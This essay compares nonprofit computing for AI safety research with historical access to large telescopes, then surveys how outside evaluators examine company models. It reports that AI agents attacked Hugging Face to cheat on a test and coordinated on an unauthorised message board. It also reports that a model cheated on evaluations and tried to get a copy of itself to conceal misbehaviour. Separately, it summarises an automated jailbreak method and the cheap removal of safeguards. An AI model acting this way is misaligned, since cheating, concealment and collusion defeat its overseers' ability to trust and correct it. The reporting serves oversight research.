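The employees will decide for themselves where to give, but TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the personal links that make this likely. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who arranged Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports disagreement over whether such a concentration of money would be good for the causes.

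Global health and animal welfare groups are also preparing for donations. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026 because it expected much more money for such work. But even a small share of the total would change the finances of safety research. One per cent of $250 billion is $2.5 billion, more than double what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

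## Computing and models that nonprofits did pay for

Shares in Anthropic gave donors no computing to lend to outside researchers. Some donors paid for computing directly, but their purchases for safety research were usually small. The largest philanthropic purchases served commercial customers and biologists.

### Clusters for safety researchers

Open Philanthropy paid for computing at the University of California, Berkeley, three times. The first grant was for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group that studies how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. Some time after an earlier grant in November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university researchers. The money was for an "in-house compute cluster" (a group of computers that work together), further computing resources and a part-time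 administrator. "In-house" suggests that CHAI or the nonprofit would own the cluster, though some of the other resources may have been rented.

The second grant went to an organisation called Hofvarpnir Studios. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios* lists $1,443,540 over three years from March 2022 to "create and maintain" a cluster for the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, and for CHAI's researchers. The wording suggests that Hofvarpnir ran its own hardware, but it could also have rented the machines.

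In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,587,634 over three years, this time to the university itself. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*, the grant was to help Steinhardt's laboratory with "purchasing compute", which could mean buying chips or renting them. Annual spending on the laboratory's computing rose from about $481,000 under the 2022 grant to about $863,000 under the new one.

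The three grants total $5.16 million. The notices describe what the computing was for but not what researchers later did with it, so it is hard to link particular discoveries to the grants.

The results are much easier to trace at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It offers safety researchers free computing on a cluster of 256 A100s, an Nvidia GPU released in 2020. The cluster is on Oracle's cloud, so Oracle presumably owns the machines and the Center rents them. The Center's staff decide who may use the cluster and help researchers run their experiments.

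The Center lists about 50 papers and projects that the cluster supported. In one, Andy Zou and five colleagues found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, which then gave harmful answers such as instructions for building a bomb. Their method used the weights of open models to search for a string of text that made a refusal less likely. The same strings often worked on companies' models whose weights the researchers had never seen, so in this case findings from open-weight models carried over to products that people were using.

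Another group spent a few hundred dollars altering Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, so that it refused fewer than 1 per cent of harmful instructions. This showed how cheaply someone with the weights could remove a developer's safeguards. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that works by putting a fixed set of unrelated questions to a model after a suspected lie and using the answers to judge whether it was lying. A broad study of the trustworthiness of GPT models, including bias, privacy and toxic language, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

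None of this work required the researchers to train a large language model from scratch, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes of memory. The Center for AI Safety's cluster has 32 machines, each with eight GPUs that together hold 640 gigabytes. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, which needs about 810 gigabytes, would fit on two machines. Dozens of groups could therefore study substantial models at once, provided somebody else had trained them. The Center keeps shared copies of popular open-weight models on the cluster so that users do not have to download their own.

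The cluster's rules favour many small experiments over a few large ones. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* restricts use to approved projects on machine learning safety. A job may run for at most 48 hours unless staff agree to more, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Users may be unable to reserve GPUs in the weeks before conference deadlines. The Center now accepts new outside applicants only if they hold a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences.

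Open Philanthropy was also a major supporter of the Center, but its grants were not specifically for computing. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records $5.16 million in general support in November 2022 and about $4 million more in 2023. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about one year of operations. It is unclear how much of the grant money went to the cluster. When a funder leaves, a laboratory that owns its GPUs can keep using them as long as it can pay for electricity and repairs, whereas one that rents them has to find a new source for the whole bill.

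### What 256 GPUs could train

A rough calculation shows how far these clusters were from the frontier. The time needed to train a model is

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*),

where *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run, *N* is the number of GPUs, *p* is the peak speed of each GPU and *u* is the fraction of that speed which the run achieves in practice.

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion FLOP a second in the number format developers commonly use for training. Forty per cent of that peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. At that rate, the Center's cluster would perform 256 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

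For a language model of the usual design, *C* is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, its leading model in March 2023, but outsiders estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

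At 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the cluster could train GPT-3 in about 109 days and GPT-4 in about 20 years. If the cluster had 80 GPUs, as some later reports state, training GPT-3 would take nearly a year.

These times assume that one team has every GPU, nothing breaks and the first attempt succeeds. Real projects also need many smaller experiments beforehand. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, rather than the assumed 40 per cent, the GPT-4 run would take eight years. The Center's rules would also prevent either run. Even a user who obtained all 256 GPUs for the 48-hour maximum could complete only about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3 required.

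The cluster worked well for studying models, which suited the experiments on the Center's list, but it was poorly suited to making models. The researchers therefore depended on whichever models companies and other developers chose to release.

### Voltage Park

A much larger purchase became public in October 2023. Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023) reported that Voltage Park had bought 24,000 Nvidia H100s, the successor to the A100, for roughly $500 million. That is about $21,000 per GPU. The chief executive, Eric Park, gave the number of chips in an interview.

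The money came from Jed McCaleb, who had made his fortune from cryptocurrency companies. Reuters called Voltage Park a nonprofit, but Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* explains that it was a wholly owned subsidiary of McCaleb's nonprofit foundation, the Navigation Fund, which would receive any profit. The foundation therefore owned the hardware through a company it controlled, which the Rockefeller boards had never done at Palomar.

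But Voltage Park's users were customers. It planned to rent GPUs to large businesses, start-ups, universities and nonprofits, and Park said he wanted to help those who had to wait months or pay "exorbitant sums" for hardware. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* gives the advertised price as $1.89 per GPU per hour. Safety researchers with the money could rent GPUs from Voltage Park like anyone else.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP a second in the same number format, a little over three times that of an A100. At 40 per cent of peak, 24,000 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. They could have trained GPT-3 in about nine hours and GPT-4 in 24 days.

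These figures are a theoretical maximum, because Voltage Park did not plan to put all the chips in one place. It chose sites in Texas, Virginia and Washington, and a training run slows down badly if its GPUs have to exchange data over long distances. A more realistic estimate is based on a cluster that one customer used. Imbue, which trains its own language models, worked with Voltage Park's engineers to prepare a single cluster of 4,088 H100s. On the same assumptions, that cluster could have trained GPT-4 in a little under five months.

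GPT-4 was still among the best models in the world when Voltage Park announced its purchase, so a foundation had bought enough computing to train a frontier model, although it would also have needed researchers, data and a great deal of engineering. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2025 that philanthropists would not be building giant data centres, but "that's never been the role for philanthropy anyway". He was right about most donors, but Voltage Park was a large exception. Few people in philanthropy seem to regard it as one, perhaps because it operated as a business.

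Renting out the chips could also pay for them. If customers had rented all 24,000 at $1.89 an hour for the whole year, Voltage Park would have taken in about $397 million. At that rate, revenue would have covered the purchase price in 15 months, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. No cloud company keeps every chip busy, and rental prices change, but a foundation could reasonably hope to make money from this purchase, unlike from a cluster that researchers use for free.

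The Navigation Fund also intended to support AI safety through ordinary grants. EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* cites a 2023 job notice for someone to distribute $20 million a year to the field. The GPUs cost as much as 25 years of grants at that rate. The fund's other interests include climate change, farm animal welfare and open science, according to Grantable, a database for charities seeking funds.

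The fund could have lent safety researchers five per cent of its GPUs, or 1,200 H100s, which would have been about 15 times as fast as the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster. At the advertised rate, it would have given up about $20 million a year in rent, the same amount as its planned safety grants. Cash grants let recipients choose between computing and salaries, so lending GPUs would not necessarily have been the better use of the money.

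Voltage Park became part of a larger commercial company in January 2026, when it completed a merger with Lightning AI, which makes software for building and running AI models. The merged company is called Lightning AI. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Voltage Park, puts its value at over $2.5 billion. Voltage Park reports that the merged company owns more than 36,000 GPUs, some of them newer than the H100, and that its recurring revenue has passed $500 million a year.

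ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026), which relays a Forbes report, states that the Navigation Fund had established Voltage Park with a $900 million grant and would keep a significant stake after the merger. The larger sum presumably includes running costs and chips bought after the first 24,000. Before the merger, the foundation owned all of Voltage Park.

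The original GPUs were soon surpassed. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs of a later generation to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Voltage Park bought less than a quarter as many in total in 2023, and each chip was slower.

### A cluster for biology

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, bought computing for its own scientists. In *Chan Zuckerberg Science To Build AI GPU Cluster To Model Cell Systems*, it announced a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs for research into how healthy and diseased cells work. Data Center Dynamics identified the GPUs as H100s and noted that the initiative is not itself a registered nonprofit.

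The initiative gave the money for the equipment to the CZ Biohub Network, a group of nonprofit research institutes it had founded. Biohub bought the machines, and its own high-performance computing specialists designed the system. Of all the AI clusters that donors have paid for, this one is the most like Hale's observatory at Mount Wilson, because the patron's institute employed the researchers and owned their equipment, much as the Carnegie Institution did there.

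Biohub wanted to train models that predict how different types of cell behave. Its training data included measurements of more than 50 million individual cells, about three-quarters of which came from scientists outside the initiative. It has since released several models for free. One, VariantFormer, uses a person's genetic variations to predict how active each gene will be in different tissues. Another, scLDM, generates realistic artificial single-cell data.

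The initiative later merged its scientific teams into a single organisation called Biohub and took on the staff of EvolutionaryScale, a company that had built large AI models of biology. These researchers moved from a company to a nonprofit, the reverse of the move OpenAI's researchers made in 2019. Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* sets a target of 10,000 GPUs by 2028.

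*Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) describes an expansion that will bring the institute's cluster to 1,144 GPUs. The institute's executive director said that very few academic institutions anywhere offered so much computing to a research community of that size. The Kempner Institute studies natural and artificial intelligence, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative includes it when describing its own scientific institutes.

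The table applies the earlier calculation to each cluster. Biohub's row uses the announced minimum of 1,000 GPUs and is included only to compare scale, since Biohub had no plans to train a model like GPT-4.

| Cluster | GPUs | FLOP a second at 40% of peak | Time to train GPT-3 | Time to train GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 256 A100s | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 109 days | 20 years |
| Biohub, as first announced | 1,000 H100s | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 9 days | 19 months |
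| Imbue's cluster from Voltage Park | 4,088 H100s | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 days | 5 months |
| All of Voltage Park's first purchase | 24,000 H100s | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 9 hours | 24 days |

Biohub's first cluster was about 12 times as fast as the Center for AI Safety's. Donors were evidently willing to pay for large scientific computers in the 2020s, and at least one bought them for its own institute.

### Nonprofits that trained models

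A few nonprofits have trained their own models rather than only studying other people's. OpenAI did so while it was funded by donations. The laboratories that have remained nonprofits have trained smaller models than the leading companies but have published much more about them.

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3. Their largest language model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. It was then the largest open-weight model of its type. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the GPUs, the most expensive part of the project. EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit only in early 2023.

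By 2025 EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million. Its supporters included Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, as well as two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Stella Biderman, its leader, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a well-known venture capitalist had promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. She refused, but foundations still asked her how they could be sure that EleutherAI would not "pull an OpenAI". OpenAI's history had made donors more cautious about funding another nonprofit laboratory.

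EleutherAI has stopped trying to build the largest open models, because others with far bigger budgets now build them. It studies how AI systems reach their decisions, maintains datasets for training and advises on policy, with help from hundreds of volunteers. Companies have hired away some of its staff for three or four times their previous pay.

Its smaller models have been particularly useful for research. The Pythia series has models of up to 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI published copies of each from 154 points during training, along with the order of the training data. Researchers can use these to see when a model acquires an ability and what data it had been trained on by then. Most developers of open-weight models release only the finished weights, which aren't enough to study this. The Center for AI Safety keeps Pythia and other models ready on its cluster, so researchers there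 can do this work without depending on a frontier company for the model or the hardware.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is older and much better funded. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, a year before OpenAI, and later endowed it with $125 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes its mission as similar to OpenAI's and its funding as comparable. In 2025 it won a further $152 million for open models from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, about half from each. With private, public and corporate support, Ai2 depends less on any one donor than OpenAI did on Musk.

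In March 2025 Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, which it had trained on Google's cloud. Ai2 trained the model on about 6 trillion tokens, which by the formula above took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was roughly four times as much as GPT-3 took, but only 6 per cent of the estimate for GPT-4, a model that was already two years old. Ai2 published the training data and code as well as the weights, so an outside researcher can search the training text for the source of a particular behaviour, or change the data and train the model again.

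Safety is only part of the work of Ai2, which has increasingly turned to tools that companies have little commercial reason to build. Its Skylight system detects illegal fishing, and EarthRanger, which tracks wildlife, helped conservationists identify the first documented case of avian flu in a wild cougar. Ted Schmitt, who directs its conservation work, said Ai2 no longer needed to do some things because companies would do them anyway. He named policy, ethics, safety and access for poorer countries as gaps that companies were likely to leave.

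LawZero is the laboratory most directly concerned with safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and have no goals of its own. Such a system could check an AI agent's plans and block any action with too high an estimated probability of harm.

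A checker of this kind may need to be about as capable as the agent it checks, or it could miss the danger in a clever plan. Bengio intended to start with open-weight models that others had trained, to show that the method worked. He then hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for frontier-scale training, which LawZero could not have paid for from its initial funds. On the assumptions above, training GPT-4 would take about 14 million H100-hours and cost about $27 million at Voltage Park's 2023 price. One successful run would have used nearly all of LawZero's starting money, and by 2025 the resulting model would have been two years behind the frontier.

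## How astronomers and safety researchers use instruments they do not own

Few nonprofits can afford to train a frontier model, so most safety researchers study models that belong to someone else. Many American astronomers were once in a similar position, because the Carnegie Institution and Caltech owned the country's largest telescopes and astronomers from elsewhere could use them only as guests.

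### Outsiders at Mount Wilson and Palomar

The 1948 agreement between Carnegie and Caltech covered only their own staffs. However good their plans were, other astronomers needed an invitation or a fellowship, and the two institutions decided who received one.

Women faced a further barrier because Mount Wilson did not let them observe. The observatory's excuse was that the mountain had no suitable place for a woman to stay, although four women attended an international conference on solar research there in 1910. It did employ women as "computers", who measured photographs and did calculations, but according to Carnegie Science these jobs were badly paid and offered little chance of promotion or independent research.

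The English astronomer Margaret Burbidge applied for a Carnegie fellowship after the Second World War. The Carnegie Institution rejected her because the fellowship required work with the 100-inch telescope, which women were not allowed to use, according to Linda Hall Library's *Margaret Burbidge* (2025). In a history from Carleton College, she recalled that the man she dealt with thought she should have known the rule. The New York Academy of Sciences attributes the ban to the men in charge, who imagined that astronomers' wives would object to their husbands working at night with women.

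In 1955 Burbidge's husband Geoffrey, a theorist, took a Carnegie fellowship instead. Physics Today records that he went to Mount Wilson and she went to Caltech because of the ban. When he had telescope time, she went up the mountain as his assistant and carried on with her own research, so her observing was done under his name.

Palomar also kept women out. In 1963 or 1964 the Carnegie astronomer Allan Sandage invited Vera Rubin, who studied the motions of galaxies, to apply for time at either observatory. According to Carleton College, the form she received said that limited facilities made it impossible to accept applications from women. The missing facility was a women's lavatory. In Astronomy's *How colleagues remember astrophysics pioneer Vera Rubin*, a colleague remembers her describing slightly different wording on the form.

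In December 1965, Rubin became the first woman to observe officially at Palomar under her own name. According to Carnegie Science's *Five Objects That Tell Vera Rubin's Story*, she cut a skirt out of paper and taped it to the figure of a man on the lavatory door. Isaacs, in *Remembering Vera Rubin*, presents the episode as a battle for the 200-inch telescope, but the astronomy blog Las Campanas Belles (2015) records that she used the smaller 48-inch Schmidt telescope that night. Isaacs, then Carnegie's president, also recalls that Rubin had to fight for access after she joined the Institution. A job with one of the two institutions therefore did not guarantee a woman time at Palomar.

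Burbidge and Rubin are well known partly because they found ways around the rules. The number of women who gave up or never applied is much harder to know.

### Kitt Peak and the nights at Keck

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, responded to the shortage of telescopes by paying for a national observatory. Universities formed an association in 1957 to run it, and the following year they chose Kitt Peak, Arizona, as the site. Astronomers from any institution could propose a project, and a committee awarded telescope time to the best proposals. Successful applicants did not have to pay for that time or know anyone on the staff.

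The national observatory had no telescope close to the size of Palomar's 200-inch until 1973, 25 years after the 200-inch was dedicated. Its new 158-inch telescope on Kitt Peak collected about 62 per cent as much light. Open competition also spread observing time too thinly for projects as long as Hubble's.

By the 1990s private money had again bought the largest telescopes. The W. M. Keck Foundation paid for most of the twin 10-metre Keck telescopes in Hawaii, each of which collects more than six times as much light as the telescope on Kitt Peak. This time the NSF bought observing nights from the private owners by paying for new instruments at their observatories, and any American astronomer could compete for those nights. The National Optical Astronomy Observatory (NOAO), which ran Kitt Peak, dates the scheme to 2002 in its *Telescope System Instrumentation Program FY11 Program Announcement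 and Proposal Solicitation* and says it followed a national review of astronomers' priorities.

Physics Today's *Keck Doors Opened* (2002) gives the terms of an early exchange. Keck won $3.89 million for instruments and had to provide time worth half that amount, with a night valued at $47,400:

($3.89 million ÷ 2) ÷ $47,400 ≈ 41 nights.

Keck would provide these nights over about two years, out of roughly 1,460 nights on its two telescopes, so outsiders gained less than 3 per cent of the time. The NSF paid about $95,000 per night, but the money also bought instruments that Keck's own astronomers could keep using. According to Keck Observatory, private observatories competed for the grants and astronomers for the nights. The programme later also paid for upgrades and improvements to operations.

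Public access has weaknesses too. The NSF gave outsiders a fair way to apply for telescope time, but it could not promise them a permanent supply of nights. In 2012 a review for the agency recommended that it give up some of its telescopes. Twenty astronomers from small colleges and universities warned that this would remove about three-quarters of the roughly 800 nights a year then open to all, according to the National Academies. *Optimizing the U.S. Ground-Based Optical and Infrared Astronomy System* (National Research Council, 2015) describes a plan to devote the large Kitt Peak telescope mainly to one Department of Energy experiment for several years. It adds that even astronomers with access to private telescopes usually lacked the full range they needed.

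### Ways to study a company's model

Safety researchers have no equivalent of Kitt Peak for frontier models. They have several other routes, each of which shows them different things.

| Route | What researchers can study | What they usually cannot study | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The model's answers to their prompts | Its weights, internal computation and training | The company |
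| Early access before release | The same, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning | Earlier versions and the company's own use of the model | The company, sometimes at a government's request |
| Internal records | What models did during training, tests and internal use | Anything the company leaves out | The company |
| Work inside the company | Training runs, monitoring and what employees know | Whatever the agreement excludes | The company, within the terms of the agreement |
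| Open-weight models | The model's internal computation and the effects of altering it | Closed models, and often the training data | Nobody, once researchers have downloaded the weights |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what researchers can and cannot learn about a model through an API. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and answered a questionnaire about risk, but because the model cheated, METR's estimates of its time horizon still ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks. The estimate became 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

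METR concluded that the OpenAI model was probably not far beyond other leading systems. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on test scores that OpenAI had given it.

Misconduct was harder to assess. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if the next model misbehaves less often in tests, it may be more trustworthy or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators cannot tell which from a conventional evaluation before release, because they would need to see the company's internal systems.

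Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, makes a broader case against testing only the finished model. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. A dangerous model could do harm in that period, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot assess by prompting the model. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

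Governments can also affect early access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company first limited the new models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who the partners were. Researchers outside this group had to wait, whatever OpenAI thought of their research.

### Six days with OpenAI's records

Outsiders had an unusual chance to study a company's internal records after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The attack happened during development, so testing the finished model before release could not have caught it.

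METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated events between 26 June and 13 July with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Outsiders with only API access could not have studied this because they would not have seen the message board or the agents' reasoning during the attack.

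According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave the investigators only two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

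Wijk and colleagues were limited mainly by time, and more openness about the records would not have given them more of it. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report. But OpenAI controlled the length of their visits as well as the records, so they could not stay until they had checked everything.

### What open-weight models offer

Researchers who use open-weight models do not depend on a company's continued goodwill. The company may stop releasing new models, but it cannot take back the copies researchers already have, so they can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

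The main drawback of open-weight models is that they tend to trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months on its general index of capabilities. The lag varies widely between abilities, and a single release can change it quickly. A few months rarely matter for research on basic questions, such as how a model stores facts, but they matter more if a researcher wants to warn people about a danger that has only just appeared in the leading models.

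Even with a fully up-to-date open-weight model, researchers would need AI companies' cooperation to answer some questions, such as how well OpenAI monitors its own agents or how Anthropic responds when a training run goes wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", independent researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Several AI companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

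They had yet to agree on terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

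Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a week later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is at this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. METR is at the highest tier.

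OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

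| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Main access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or commercial reasons | Anything beyond the agreed material, unless OpenAI approves a request |
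| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Right to explain limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined |

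The restriction on internal-only models is serious for Transluce. The attack on Hugging Face showed that models can cause harm during development, but Transluce may publish only what it learns about models that OpenAI has released. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the complete findings, and the public will have to trust it to act on them.

Apollo faces a similar difficulty with what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement.

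METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed access. It will be able to test copies of the model from different stages of the run and compare them with OpenAI's monitoring records. It lacked this kind of evidence when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

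Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

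Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, takes a middle position. He welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose work seems to him more like contract work for OpenAI. That is fair, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. They may still make the models safer, but the public will learn less from them than from an independent assessment.

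Who pays the evaluators also matters. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. Accenture meets the standard of independence less clearly than METR does.

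Employees may also hesitate to speak even when the rules allow it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to talk. If he is correct, a formal right to interview people may be less useful to evaluators at OpenAI than it appears.

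### The companies' reasons for restriction

The companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic says that details of its safety work could help malicious people, and that information about its computing and training is commercially sensitive. Reuters' sources said the companies also feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

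METR accepts part of this argument. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check reports for accidental disclosures, since otherwise they might share less. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company trains a model may explain why the model deceives people. If the company removes the training details from a report, readers may have to take the evaluator's conclusion on trust.

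Palomar's excuse for excluding women was easy to test, and Rubin refuted it with a piece of paper. A company's claim about trade secrets is harder for outsiders to test, because they would need to see the secret. METR cannot reveal what Anthropic redacts, but it can publicly challenge the redactions, which helps because a company that redacts too much then at least risks embarrassment.

The companies also gain from outside scrutiny. OpenAI says independent testing protects it against simply confirming its own beliefs. But this benefit gives a company a reason to admit the evaluators it finds useful, who may not be the ones the public would choose. The evaluators also have no say in decisions about access comparable to the seats Carnegie's astronomers held on Palomar's committee.

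### Public computing and government institutes

Governments have begun to provide computing for researchers, much as the NSF provided telescopes at Kitt Peak. In 2024 the NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers apply for time on computers that public bodies and companies supply. The NSF also funds NDIF, a more specialised project.

Britain opened Isambard-AI, a large public computer for AI research, at the University of Bristol in 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each containing a GPU roughly as fast as an H100. Under the same assumptions as for the nonprofit clusters, the whole machine would perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, about 67 times as many as the Center for AI Safety's cluster, and could train GPT-4 in about three and a half months. But many projects share it, so no safety group could expect to use the whole machine for months.

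Public computing spares researchers the cost of GPUs but does not give them the weights of closed models. An astronomer who won a night at Kitt Peak received a complete telescope, whereas a researcher who wins time on Isambard-AI receives only the computer and still has to find a model to run on it. That model has to be open-weight or a smaller one that the researcher has trained.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test leading companies' models under agreements with those companies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that the institutes' work on capabilities and biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems. The institutes can also receive security information that a company would not give to a university. But their own staff do the testing, and a university researcher cannot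 apply to them for a week with an unreleased model the way an astronomer could apply for nights at Kitt Peak.

An exchange like the one with Keck would come closer. A government could pay a company for a fixed amount of access each year and let an independent committee award it to researchers. The companies would still set security rules, but they would no longer choose the research. METR's experience suggests that researchers would need more than API access to answer the most important questions.

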